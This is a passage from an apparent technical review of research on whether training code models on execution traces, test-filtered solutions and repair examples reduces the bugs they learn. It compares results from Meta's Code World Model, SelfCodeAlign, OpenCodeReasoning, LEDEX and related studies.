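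Meta applied the same reasoning to the agent sessions, where it is less convincing. In 45% of them, the agent had to repair a bug that Meta had inserted, for example by swapping two variables, replacing an operator or deleting a `return`. Meta checked that each change made tests fail. In the other 55%, the agent worked on real issues from GitHub. Meta kept both successful and failed sessions because the aim was to teach how a software environment responds, and a failed edit followed by a test failure is a true record of that. But the model also learned to predict the agent's own edits, and Meta excluded a random half of the environment's responses from the training loss. Learning to predict bad edits trains the model to make them. Python traces don't have this problem because each line follows from the program rather than from an agent's choice, which may be wrong.

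All of this data went into a mid-training stage of 5 trillion tokens, after 8 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training. These new kinds of data made up 30% of the stage, general code 40%, and repeated pre-training data 30%.

Meta trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, to find out what each kind of data contributed. The models all had the same 6 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 1 trillion tokens of mid-training on different mixtures. The tests included CruxEval and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for the model to fix.

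| Added to mid-training | CruxEval outputs | CruxEval inputs | Penalty on correct patches | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points, so the model learned what code does. But the share of issues it fixed went from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one issue in 500. The penalty column is the closest measure here to a preference for correct code, since the penalty falls when the model assigns a higher probability to patches that fix the issue. Training on pull requests (proposed code changes from GitHub) lowered the penalty from 0.64 to 0.55, and adding traces lowered it only from 0.55 to 0.54.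 A test for learned bugs would also need to measure the penalty on the faulty code that each patch replaced.

Training on the agent sessions did increase the share of issues fixed, by 3.7 percentage points. The sessions contain test results as well as program behavior, so the gain is consistent with the view that a model needs to learn what counts as a failure. But the sessions also closely resemble the benchmark, and familiarity with that kind of work could explain the gain.

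On CruxEval, more than 96% of the steps in the full-size model's predicted traces match the real ones exactly, and 88% of its final outputs are correct. When it reasons in English instead, 94.3% of its outputs are correct, but it uses 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. The two methods fail on different programs. In one example, the function inserts items into a list while looping over it, and the model gets the answer right with a trace but wrong with reasoning. In another, a single line contains a complicated expression, and only reasoning gives the right answer.

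Meta also demonstrated a way to use trace prediction more directly for writing code. The model predicts the trace of a function that doesn't exist yet, checks that the trace ends in the required output, and assembles the function from the lines in the trace. In the published example, a contest problem about pigs at a convention, the model classifies its trace as correct for the sample input and extracts a program that loops over every minute for every query. At the problem's limits of a million minutes and 200,000 queries, the inner loop would run 200 billion times, so the program would almost certainly run out of time. This slowness isn't visible in a trace of a three-query example.

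### Studies that found little or no benefit

Smaller experiments have mostly given discouraging results for code generation. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of 10% execution traces and 90% ordinary fine-tuning data. With the best trace layout, pass@1 rose from 56.7% to 58.5% on HumanEval, a gain of three problems out of 164, and from 52.2% to 53.0% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. With the dynamic layout, the HumanEval score fell to 53.7%. The researchers found no conclusive improvement on coding benchmarks. *CWM* nevertheless cites this work as evidence that traces improve code generation.

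Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They attached traces to examples of buggy programs and their repairs, fine-tuned each model on these, and then trained it further on tasks such as code generation. They also trained a matched version on the same repair examples without traces. The table gives pass@1 on MBPP, on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks, and on the easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench.

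| Model and benchmark | Untuned | Code-generation data only | Repair data, no traces | Repair data with traces: average of five layouts (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 71.9 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 76.1 (74.4–77.2) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 41.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 44.8 (44.0–45.7) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 40.8 | 12.6 | 35.7 | 31.5 (29.0–36.1) |
| Llama 3.1, MBPP | 58.6 | 73.7 | 59.1 | 60.3 (59.4–61.9) |
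| Llama 3.1, BigCodeBench | 31.4 | 44.1 | 31.6 | 31.7 (30.4–33.4) |
| Llama 3.1, LiveCodeBench | 27.3 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 13.2 (9.7–16.0) |
| Gemma 2, MBPP | 63.7 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 60.6 (58.1–62.9) |
| Gemma 2, BigCodeBench | 29.8 | 26.8 | 25.1 | 28.0 (26.9–29.5) |
| Gemma 2, LiveCodeBench | 32.8 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.4 (8.0–13.0) |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the trace-trained models did better on average than the matched version without traces in seven of the nine rows and worse in two. Their mean advantage was about one point, which could easily be noise because the researchers report only one score per model. Wang and colleagues conclude that traces have limited value, and point out that a model without them had the best score in seven rows. That count is misleading because the matched version never came first. The untuned model had the best score in five of those rows, and the model trained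 only on code-generation data had the best score in the other two.

The results for program repair are less favorable to traces. For all three base models, trace-trained models scored on average 0.5 to 2.6 points below the matched version, even though the traces came with repair examples. Only the SemCoder layout beat the matched version every time, by at most 1.3 points.

Fine-tuning itself lowered scores far more than traces could have raised them. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.3% to 8.4% after fine-tuning without traces, and to between 9.7% and 16.0% with them. A benefit of one or two points from traces would be hard to detect when the training does this much harm.

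The most negative result comes from Di Menna and colleagues, who trained CodeT5+, a model with only 220 million parameters, to rewrite slow C++ programs as faster ones that still gave the right output on every available test. Before learning this task, some versions of the model learned to predict facts about execution from about 96,000 traces. Others alternated this with filling in masked tokens of ordinary code.

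| Prediction task before optimization training | Correct programs, traces only | Correct programs, traces and masked code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 18.75% | n/a |
| How often each line runs | 12.36% | 11.97% |
| Which lines run | 14.84% | 14.45% |
| Which branches run | 13.93% | 13.15% |
| Final state of the variables | 15.49% | 14.97% |

All eight trace-trained versions broke more programs than the baseline. In a separate test, the researchers wrote the execution facts into the slow program as comments. With these comments, 8.65% to 12.71% of programs were correct, compared with 12.06% without them.

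The drop may have occurred because the model partly forgot how to write programs while learning to produce lists of labels in the trace stage. Practice on masked code should have reduced the forgetting, but the versions that included it did slightly worse in every row. The baseline had no extra stage, so the comparison doesn't show whether the traces caused the drop or any extra stage would have. Training another version on ordinary C++ code in that stage would have separated the two explanations.

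### Models that check their own programs

A model that can predict a program's output could use this skill to check programs it has written. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. They first fine-tuned the models on about 80 million English explanations of execution traces. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correctly predicted output and −1 for a wrong one.

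The explanations alone raised output prediction on CruxEval from 48.5% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. On standard coding benchmarks, the researchers report only that performance did not get worse. Meta's smaller models showed the same pattern.

The gains in writing code came from using the models' predictions to choose between programs. For each contest problem, the model wrote several candidate programs and predicted what each would print on the public tests, which are the one to four examples in the problem statement. It then submitted the candidate whose predicted outputs matched the most tests. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 5.5 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, although its results section gives a range of 2 to 8 points. The prompt already included the expected outputs, so the models had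 been writing programs that contradicted the examples they were given.

In another version, the model wrote one program, predicted its outputs and then decided whether to submit or revise it. Code World Model trained this way solved 63.2% of 282 contest problems, compared with 60.8% when trained to answer in a single attempt. With real execution instead of predictions, the figure was 65.3%.

The first drafts were correct 57.8% of the time, less often than the single-attempt model's programs (60.8%). The improvement therefore came from revision, which fixed 10.4% of programs and broke 5.0%. A bug the model had learned could still appear in the draft as often as before, and revision would remove it only if one of the public tests triggered it.

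The same procedure lowered pass@1 on these problems for models that hadn't been trained to use it, by 4.8 points for the original Code World Model and 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B. These models often predicted the outputs wrongly and failed to use the feedback.

The training data for output prediction may also have a weakness, because Maimon and colleagues kept only correct solutions in the reinforcement learning stage, reasoning that all correct solutions give the same output. A model that practices only on correct programs could learn to predict what a program is supposed to print, and so miss the errors it needs to find. The researchers reduced this risk by hiding the problem statement and the expected output during each prediction. When tested on its own programs, both correct and incorrect, the jointly trained Code World Model predicted 80.2% of outputs correctly on one benchmark and 86.5%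 on the other. Separate figures for the incorrect programs would show whether the risk is real.

### Where predicted traces go wrong

A model can catch a bug this way only if it predicts the faulty behavior correctly. Rahmani found that Code World Model's mistakes disproportionately involved strings, which were 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. Lists accounted for only 9% of the wrong predictions.

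To separate the effect of strings from the effect of program length, Rahmani combined simple functions into chains. The model made no mistakes on chains of five functions that used numbers, lists or other non-string data, though there were only ten chains of each type. On individual string functions, its average accuracy was 95.3%. If mistakes were independent, it would get about 79% of five-function string chains right (0.953⁵), but it got only 25% right.

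Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, which can group the same characters differently depending on their neighbors. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when `a-.-.b` is encoded, so the model has trouble finding where to split the string. Many of the errors involve indexing and slicing near a boundary, where off-by-one bugs also occur. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found string indexing to be a main source of mistakes. The model may follow a list slice such as `items[-n:]` more easily than the same slice of a string.

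Long runs cause other problems. Some traces exceed the model's output token limit. In others, the model gets the next line of the program wrong, which makes every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right state 90% of the time after 128 steps.

CruxEval can't show whether a model confuses what a function is meant to do with what it actually does, an error that matters for learned bugs. The CruxEval functions reproduced in these papers have names like `f` and no description, so nothing indicates what they are meant to do. A harder test would use functions like `longest`, where the name and docstring both suggest "plum" but the code returns "fig".

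Traces from other languages and larger programs are now available for training. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) describes CodeTrace, a collection of 1.3 million programs with traces in 14 languages. A language model rewrote 4 million source files to print events such as loop steps, branches and changes in variables, and wrote three to five test runs for each file. The researchers ran every program three times and discarded those with empty or inconsistent traces, about 75% of the total. On a benchmark made the same way, Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, predicted only 5.6% of traces exactly.

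CodeTrace is less suited to studying bugs than its size suggests. Gupta and colleagues started with files that a model had scored at least 7 out of 10 for quality, while the average in most languages was below 5. The traces also come from the rewritten programs, and the rewriting may have removed some bugs and added others. The group's 3-billion-parameter models score 83.5% on HumanEval, but they were trained on a mixture of synthetic data, so the score is weak evidence of what traces alone contribute.

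### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement disappears when output prediction and code generation are considered separately. Training on execution traces greatly improved output prediction in the large experiments, but no experiment found a large improvement in the programs that models write on their first attempt.

Some studies found no effect on either predicting execution or writing code because they used too little trace data. Wang and colleagues trained on 20 to 33 million tokens of traces, while Meta's smaller models had a mid-training stage of a trillion tokens. Even the best trace layout in Wang and colleagues' study raised output prediction on CruxEval by only 0.7 to 4.0 points over the matched version. Those models had barely learned to follow execution, so the study can't show how that ability would affect writing code. Meta's smaller models had learned it, so their flat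 score on SWE-bench Verified is stronger evidence that the ability doesn't automatically improve code writing.

The stage of training probably matters too. Meta mixed traces with general code and older data over a long period, which should make a model less likely to lose its ability to program. Di Menna and colleagues added a separate stage of trace training for a small model. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning hurt performance on contest problems whether or not the training data included traces.

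The trace format limits what a model can learn about bugs. Di Menna and colleagues replaced the values of variables with broad categories, so an ordinary positive integer became "positive". If a function should return 5 but returns 6, both values get the same label, and the trace doesn't show the off-by-one error, as it would with full values. The choice of runs also limits what a model can learn. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues discarded every input that caused a runtime error, so their training data left out the crashes that first reveal many bugs. Meta's trace format includes exceptions.

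Meta's comparison also stopped before reinforcement learning, the stage where Meta expected traces to be most useful. Meta reasoned that if a model can already predict how programs behave, reinforcement learning can mainly teach it which ones earn a reward. Maimon and colleagues found that training on explanations still helped after reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-7B correctly predicting 79.7% of outputs on contest programs, compared with 75.7% without the explanations. This result again measures prediction, not bugs in the code the model writes. To test Meta's expectation, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in their traces, give both the same reinforcement learning, and count the bugs in the code they write.

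## Removing training examples that fail their tests

Training on execution traces leaves every buggy program in the data. Developers more often use execution to filter the data, running tests on each program and training only on those that pass. Most experiments on this method use a language model's solutions to programming tasks rather than files from public repositories. These solutions are short and self-contained, and each comes with a task description that a person or model can use to write tests.

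### From a task to a training example

In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) published every step of one such procedure, in which the 7-billion-parameter model CodeQwen1.5 produced its own training data.

1. Collect tasks. The researchers chose 250,000 documented Python functions from 5 million in The Stack v1, a public code corpus. The model listed the programming concepts in each function and then wrote a new task that used them.
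2. Sample solutions. The model wrote several answers to each task, and tests to go with each answer.
3. Run the tests. This happened in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do any damage.
4. Select. The researchers discarded the answers that failed and picked one of the passing answers to each task at random.

Developers may take the tests from a programming contest or generate them with another model, and they may keep solutions that fail some tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) defines the filtering step as keeping a solution *s* if *V*(*s*) ≥ τ, where *V*(*s*) is the fraction of tests it passes and τ is a threshold. Developers typically set τ = 1, so a single failed test removes a solution.

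The tests check only the code they run. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) shows two passing answers to a task about removing duplicates from a list. One is 114 tokens long. The other is 6,945 because the model kept writing after the function, adding unrelated code for Android apps. A filter that removes only answers that fail their tests keeps all of it.

Filtering a model's own answers could correct a learned bug. Suppose a model writes `items[-n:]` in 30% of its answers to the `tail` task and a correct slice in the rest. If the tests include n = 0, only the correct slices pass, and fine-tuning on them makes the bug less likely. But a task contributes no training data when all of its answers fail. With ten answers per task, a model that writes the bug 30% of the time almost always produces at least one correct answer, while a model that writes it 95% of the time produces none in about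 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). So the more often a model writes a bug, the less likely filtering is to leave a correct answer to train on.

### How much of the kept data is correct

Tests make mistakes, so a filter keeps some wrong programs and discards some correct ones. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before filtering, *T* the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and *F* the share of wrong programs that they accept. Out of all programs, a fraction *pT* is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*F* is wrong and passes. The correct share of the kept programs is therefore

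*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 programs are correct (*p* = 0.4), and that 95% of the correct programs (*T* = 0.95) and 20% of the wrong ones (*F* = 0.2) pass their tests. The filter keeps 380 correct programs and 120 wrong ones, so 76% of the kept programs are correct. With better tests that only 5% of wrong programs pass (*F* = 0.05), it keeps 30 wrong programs, and the share of correct ones rises to about 93%. In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong programs by *T*/*F*.

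Rejecting correct programs affects this share much less. If *T* fell from 0.95 to 0.7 while *F* stayed at 0.05, 90% of the kept programs would still be correct, but the filter would throw away 30% of the correct programs.

*F* is an average over all wrong programs, so it can hide large differences between bugs. A program that crashes on every input fails almost any test, but the buggy `tail` passes any suite that doesn't use n = 0. If such a suite accepted all 30 buggy files from the earlier example and 95% of the 70 correct ones, the bug's share of the data would rise from 30% to 31%. A filter can therefore greatly increase the overall share of correct programs and still leave in the subtle bugs that programmers are most likely to miss.

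### Passing, failing and random examples

Three studies compared models trained on passing, failing and unfiltered solutions. Wei and colleagues used a smaller version of their dataset. The other two studies are from NVIDIA. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on contest problems, using solutions and long passages of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on more general tasks written by a language model. The table gives pass@1. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests.

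| Training data and benchmark | Unfiltered or random | Passing only | Failing only | Examples in each set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCodeAlign, HumanEval+ | 61.6 | 65.2 | 57.9 | 15,600 |
| OpenCodeReasoning, LiveCodeBench | 54.1 | 47.0 | 52.3 | 445,618 unfiltered, 151,251 in the others |
| OpenCodeReasoning, CodeContests | 16.6 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 445,618 unfiltered, 151,251 in the others |
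| OpenCodeInstruct, HumanEval+ | 77.8 | 78.4 | 75.3 | 500,000 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 70.1 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 500,000 |

The SelfCodeAlign result fits the idea that correct examples make better training data. The model solved 107 of HumanEval+'s 164 problems after training on passing answers, 101 after training on randomly chosen answers and 95 after training on failing ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the gain, because training on a larger random set of 27,700 examples also solved 101 problems (61.6%).

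In OpenCodeInstruct, filtering solved only one more HumanEval+ problem than random selection, a gain of 0.6 points. One reason is that there was less to remove, since solutions in the random sample passed 72.4% of their tests on average, whereas the pass rate before filtering in SelfCodeAlign was about 24%. OpenCodeInstruct gives another reason. Its filter deleted the whole task along with the failing answer, while SelfCodeAlign could choose a passing answer from several to the same task. When a faulty test rejected a correct answer in OpenCodeInstruct, the training set therefore lost a unique question.

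OpenCodeInstruct also includes a filter that doesn't run code. A language model scored each solution for meeting the requirements, logical correctness and handling of edge cases, and the researchers kept those with full marks. The model trained on this set was the best, scoring 80.5 on HumanEval+ and 71.4 on MBPP+, although the solutions in the set passed only 77.4% of their tests on average. The tests may have been a weak standard, since the model that wrote the solutions also wrote the tests. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the large number of perfect pass rates to the model's tendency to agree with itself. If a model fails to handle n = 0 when it writes `tail`, it may well leave that case out of the tests too.

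In OpenCodeReasoning, by contrast, the model trained on failing solutions beat the one trained on passing solutions by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, or about 15 of the 279 problems. The two scored about the same on CodeContests. The model trained on the unfiltered set did best on both benchmarks, but that set was three times as large. Separating the effect of size from that of filtering would have required training on a random sample of 151,251 solutions.

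### Why failing solutions can train a better model

Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions in OpenCodeReasoning came from harder problems than the passing ones. Training on the failing solutions therefore exposed the model to harder problems, and the reasoning in those solutions may have been largely sound even where the final program was wrong.

A filter can shift the data toward easy problems. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 solutions to easy problems, 80% of them correct, and 1,000 to hard problems, 10% of them correct. With *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.2 in the formula, the filter keeps 800 of the easy solutions and 275 of the hard ones, so easy problems go from half of the data to about three quarters. Only 95 of the 275 remaining hard solutions are correct, compared with 760 of the 800 easy ones.

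Gureja and colleagues measured the effects of difficulty and correctness separately. They fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B mostly on 70,000 synthetic examples and 70,000 public contest examples, and averaged the results of three training runs. Only the synthetic examples changed between experiments. To test difficulty, they compared a set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems to one with 20% hard and 40% easy. Training on the harder set gave a pass@1 about 6 points higher, averaged across the benchmarks, even though the researchers had accepted solutions that passed only 60% of their tests.

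To test correctness, the researchers built two sets of 41,000 examples from the same problems. For each problem, one set had a solution they classed as correct and the other had one they classed as incorrect. The model trained on the correct solutions scored 3 points higher. A filter that improves the solutions but leaves an easier set of problems could therefore lower the final score, as apparently happened in OpenCodeReasoning. The sizes of the two effects are only a rough guide, because the researchers deliberately made the difficulty mixes very different and used a language model to rate how hard each problem was.

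The benchmark probably matters too. HumanEval+ consists of short functions, so a training set that leans toward easy tasks should do less harm there than on contest problems. This would help explain why SelfCodeAlign and OpenCodeInstruct showed gains from training on passing examples and OpenCodeReasoning did not.

The 3-point advantage for correct solutions is good evidence that correctness matters, but weak evidence about subtle bugs. The "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "incorrect" ones only 5%, so the experiment compared programs that mostly worked with programs that hardly worked. If `tail` had four tests and only one of them used n = 0, the buggy version would pass 75% of them, much closer to the average for the correct set than for the incorrect one. A model could gain 3 points from this kind of filtering and still write `items[-n:]` as often as before.

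### Better tests, more tests and lower thresholds

Gureja and colleagues also had a language model write the tests in three different ways. For "minimal" tests, the model received only the problem description. For "structured" tests, it also received a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and was told to cover edge cases and logic that those tests had missed. For "contrastive" tests, it received several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail.

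All three filtered datasets contained 70,000 synthetic examples. Replacing minimal tests with structured ones raised average pass@1 by 3 points, and contrastive tests added another point. This is the most encouraging result for using execution against learned bugs, because bugs like the one in `tail` show up in edge cases. However, the better tests may also have changed which problems stayed in the data, and the researchers measured only pass rates. Counting how often each model repeated a bug that the better tests had removed from the data would have shown more directly whether filtering reduced learned bugs.

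Requiring solutions to pass a second test of the same kind improved the trained model by 3 points. With three or four tests, the model did worse than with two, and the share of hard problems in the data fell.

Extra tests can do harm by removing a larger share of the correct solutions to hard problems than to easy ones. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution to an easy problem and a 20% chance for a hard one, and that these errors are independent. After four tests, 81% of the correct solutions to easy problems remain (0.95⁴), but only 41% of those to hard problems (0.8⁴). The extra tests also remove more wrong solutions, so the data become both more correct and easier.

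Using tests from three different models, which might be expected to miss different edge cases, did not consistently improve scores when the number and complexity of the tests stayed the same. Scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but fell by 1 point in Python and 0.1 points in JavaScript.

Lowering the pass threshold can keep more of the hard problems. Gureja and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1, always with 70,000 synthetic examples, and found that 0.6 to 0.8 gave better results than 1 in most programming languages. This is partly because the tests were unreliable. In a sample of solutions that had failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers.

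The benefit of a lower threshold depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a benchmark designed to be harder than similar ones, lowering τ, the share of tests a solution must pass, from 1 to 0.7 reduced the score by half a point with minimal tests and raised it by 1 point with structured tests. A lower threshold raises both *T* and *F*. If the tests are weak, many of the added solutions are wrong, while a solution that passes 70% of a demanding suite is more likely to be correct or nearly so.

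Lowering the threshold τ could help a model solve more problems while also causing it to learn more bugs. The buggy `tail` passes three of its four tests and fails the one that uses n = 0, so it is removed at τ = 1 but returns to the training data at τ = 0.7. The lower threshold also restores useful examples of difficult problems, which may raise pass@1. If it does, a developer who looked only at pass@1 would choose 0.7 despite the known bug.

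A language model can also replace the tests. Gureja and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose the solution it judged correct from several attempts at each problem. Training on these choices worked about as well as training on solutions that passed the structured tests, although the two methods shared only about a third of their selected data. They may therefore remove different kinds of errors, so a developer could run the tests first and then have a model review the solutions that pass.

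### Experiments in which filtering changed little

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for models that reason at length about mathematics, code and science. They tried many ways of checking and filtering answers, including filtering code with unit tests written by a language model, and none improved performance significantly. Gureja and colleagues cite the unit-test filtering as a case where filtering brought no improvement over unfiltered data.

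This is strong evidence against a large general benefit from filtering, but only for this type of data, which consisted mostly of answers with long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, as in OpenCodeReasoning. The loss of hard problems could again have cancelled out the benefit of more correct answers. The experiments measured benchmark performance, not whether models trained on the filtered data repeated fewer bugs.

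A more recent ablation, in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026), used better tests. The paper's method is meant to make a model's answers more varied. Qwen3-4B wrote five solutions to each problem, each time with its earlier solutions in the prompt and an instruction to use a different approach. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to produce each solution from the problem alone. In one experiment, they compared training on all the solutions with training only on those that passed the benchmark's own tests, and evaluated both models on problems that neither had trained on.

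| Benchmark | Solutions kept by the filter | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@100 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

Fithian and colleagues focused mainly on coverage, the chance that at least one of many answers is correct, measured with pass@100. Filtering changed coverage very little on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Coverage is a poor guide to learned bugs because a model can write the same bug in 95 of 100 answers and still get full credit for the problem. The small gains in pass@1 are more relevant, and the 95% confidence intervals for all three gains exclude zero.

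Even these gains may not come from removing incorrect solutions. The researchers didn't replace the solutions they discarded, so the filtered model trained on fewer examples. In their main experiment, training for variety lowered pass@1 by 1.7 to 6.4 points compared with the original model. The filtered model may have scored higher because it trained on less of this data and so changed less. Training a third model on a random sample of the unfiltered solutions, equal in size to the filtered set, would have tested this.

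### Filtering pre-training data without running it

All of these experiments concern fine-tuning, which happens after the model has already learned from billions of tokens of unfiltered code. Removing bugs from the pre-training corpus would prevent the model from learning them in the first place, but that code is much harder to run. A file from a repository may depend on other files and on particular versions of libraries, and often has no tests. Developers therefore rely on easier checks that don't require running the code.

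Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, measured what two of these checks contribute. They started with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2 and removed the 9.7% that failed Python's built-in `compile()` function, which checks that a file is valid Python without running it. They then ran pylint, which looks for likely errors and departures from style conventions, and removed another 34.3% for scoring below 7 out of 10.

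To test each version of the data, they continued pre-training Llama 3.1 8B for 50 billion tokens. Code made up 16% of the mixture, and only the code changed between runs. The last two rows of the table are for files that a language model rewrote after both filters, first to improve their style and then to make them self-contained and more efficient.

| Code in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
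| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Files that compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Files that compile and pass the pylint threshold | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| Filtered files, rewritten for style | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| The same files, rewritten again | 54.0% | 48.1% |

Removing files that don't compile made no clear difference. The HumanEval score rose by 1 point, less than the 2.6 points the unfiltered model gained between two successive checkpoints, and the HumanEval+ score fell slightly. The pylint filter added about 2 points on both benchmarks, which is more promising but still comparable to these fluctuations. Also removing files that a language model rated as low quality added less than another point.

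Neither tool checks whether a function returns what its docstring describes, so neither would catch the bugs in `tail` and `below_zero`. When the incorrect programs all compile, `compile()` has *T* = *F* = 1, and the formula leaves the correct share at *p*, its value before filtering. Pylint could do slightly better if programmers who write tidy code also make fewer mistakes, but it would select for careful programmers rather than correct functions, and it would discard correct code that is untidy. Security scanners, which some developers use as filters, look for known dangerous patterns, so they also miss most ordinary bugs.

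Rewriting helped far more than filtering, adding about 14 points on HumanEval and 15 on HumanEval+. Fujii and colleagues didn't run tests on the rewritten files, so the language model that rewrote them may have fixed some bugs and introduced others. Models trained on the first round of rewritten files also learned their naming style, which lowered scores on MBPP by about 10 points. That round had changed function names to Python's standard style, and the trained models renamed functions the same way in their MBPP answers, but MBPP's tests call the functions by their original, often nonstandard names.

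In *UnitCoder*, Ma, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Python functions from The Stack, a pre-training corpus, choosing functions that use common packages. A fine-tuned Llama 3 70B wrote tests for each function, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox. When a function failed, another language model tried to repair it using the error messages, and the researchers kept the repaired version if it passed. They then trained InternLM2.5-7B on general fine-tuning data mixed with either the unverified functions or the verified ones.

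Verification raised the score on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calling many software libraries, from 31.1% to 35.2%. The score on its harder subset rose from 6.1% to 13.5%. Scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed, with HumanEval going from 61.0% to 61.6% and MBPP from 62.3% to 61.1%.

These gains are larger than those from `compile()` and pylint, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing buggy functions. The verified set includes repaired functions, so some of the improvement may come from the model that did the repairs. Ma and colleagues also trained their test-writing model on the 1,140 functions in BigCodeBench and their human-written tests. They excluded the functions themselves from the training loss to prevent leakage, but the model's tests could still favor code that suits this benchmark, where nearly all the improvement appeared.

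Like tests recorded from a program's own output, this filter can also miss bugs. The test writer worked from the existing function, so it could mistake a bug for the intended behavior and write tests that `tail` passes.

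## Learning from passing and failing programs together

Filtering deletes programs that fail tests, but comparing them with passing programs can show where a mistake lies. Developers can use this difference to train a model to repair failed programs, rewrite unfinished drafts that may contain a bug, or favor passing answers over failing ones.

All of these can raise the share of tasks a model solves, but not always by reducing the bugs it writes. A model that has learned to repair the bug in `tail`, rather than avoid it, may write `items[-n:]` as often as before and correct it only after a test fails.

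### Repairing failed programs

Jiang, Li and colleagues built a set of repair examples for *LEDEX* (2024). StarCoder and CodeLlama wrote 20 solutions to each of about 12,000 programming problems, and 40,780 distinct solutions failed a test. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each wrong program with its problem and its error message or failed test, and the model wrote an explanation and a corrected program. They kept the 13,735 corrections (about a third) that passed every test.

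When they fine-tuned models on these examples, they left the wrong program out of the training loss so that the models wouldn't learn to write it. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes the same precaution for training on reasoning errors. For `tail`, the loss is −log *p*(fix | task, buggy program, failure message). This loss doesn't directly lower *p*(buggy program | task), the probability that the model writes the bug in the first place. That probability can still change, because the model uses the same parameters to write programs and to fix them.

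Developers can also create the buggy programs deliberately. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,310 pairs of accepted and rejected contest submissions to write realistic bugs into correct code. They used it to make 12,629 buggy programs for a benchmark, discarding any that still passed all its tests. The same method could supply repair examples.

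### Whether the first answer improves

Jiang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 by up to 15.92 percentage points, a gain measured for StarCoder-15B on MBPP and HumanEval after one attempt at repair. With the two benchmarks weighted in the same way, the model's first answers improved by about 8.5 points, from 35.9% to 44.4%. The other 7.4 points came from better repair.

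Even the gain in first answers may have little to do with repair, because the training data also included the correct solutions that the models had sampled. Fine-tuning on those alone is ordinary filtering. Results for CodeLlama-7B, trained on repairs from three different models, support this explanation:

| Model that wrote the repairs | First answers correct | Correct after one repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
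| None (no fine-tuning) | 37.24% | 42.61% |
| CodeLlama-7B itself | 44.35% | 50.29% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 45.09% | 53.15% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.94% | 56.75% |

Training CodeLlama-7B on GPT-3.5-Turbo's repairs instead of its own raised its score by 6.5 points after repair but by only 1.6 points on first answers. If learning to repair were the main reason first answers improved, changing the source of the repairs should have affected them more.

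Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward good repairs and explanations. This raised scores after repair by up to 3.54 points. The largest gain was for CodeLlama-13B on the benchmarks with extra tests, where its first answers also improved, by 1.8 points on MBPP+ and 4.0 on HumanEval+. But CodeLlama-7B's first-answer score on MBPP fell from 48.87% to 46.54%.

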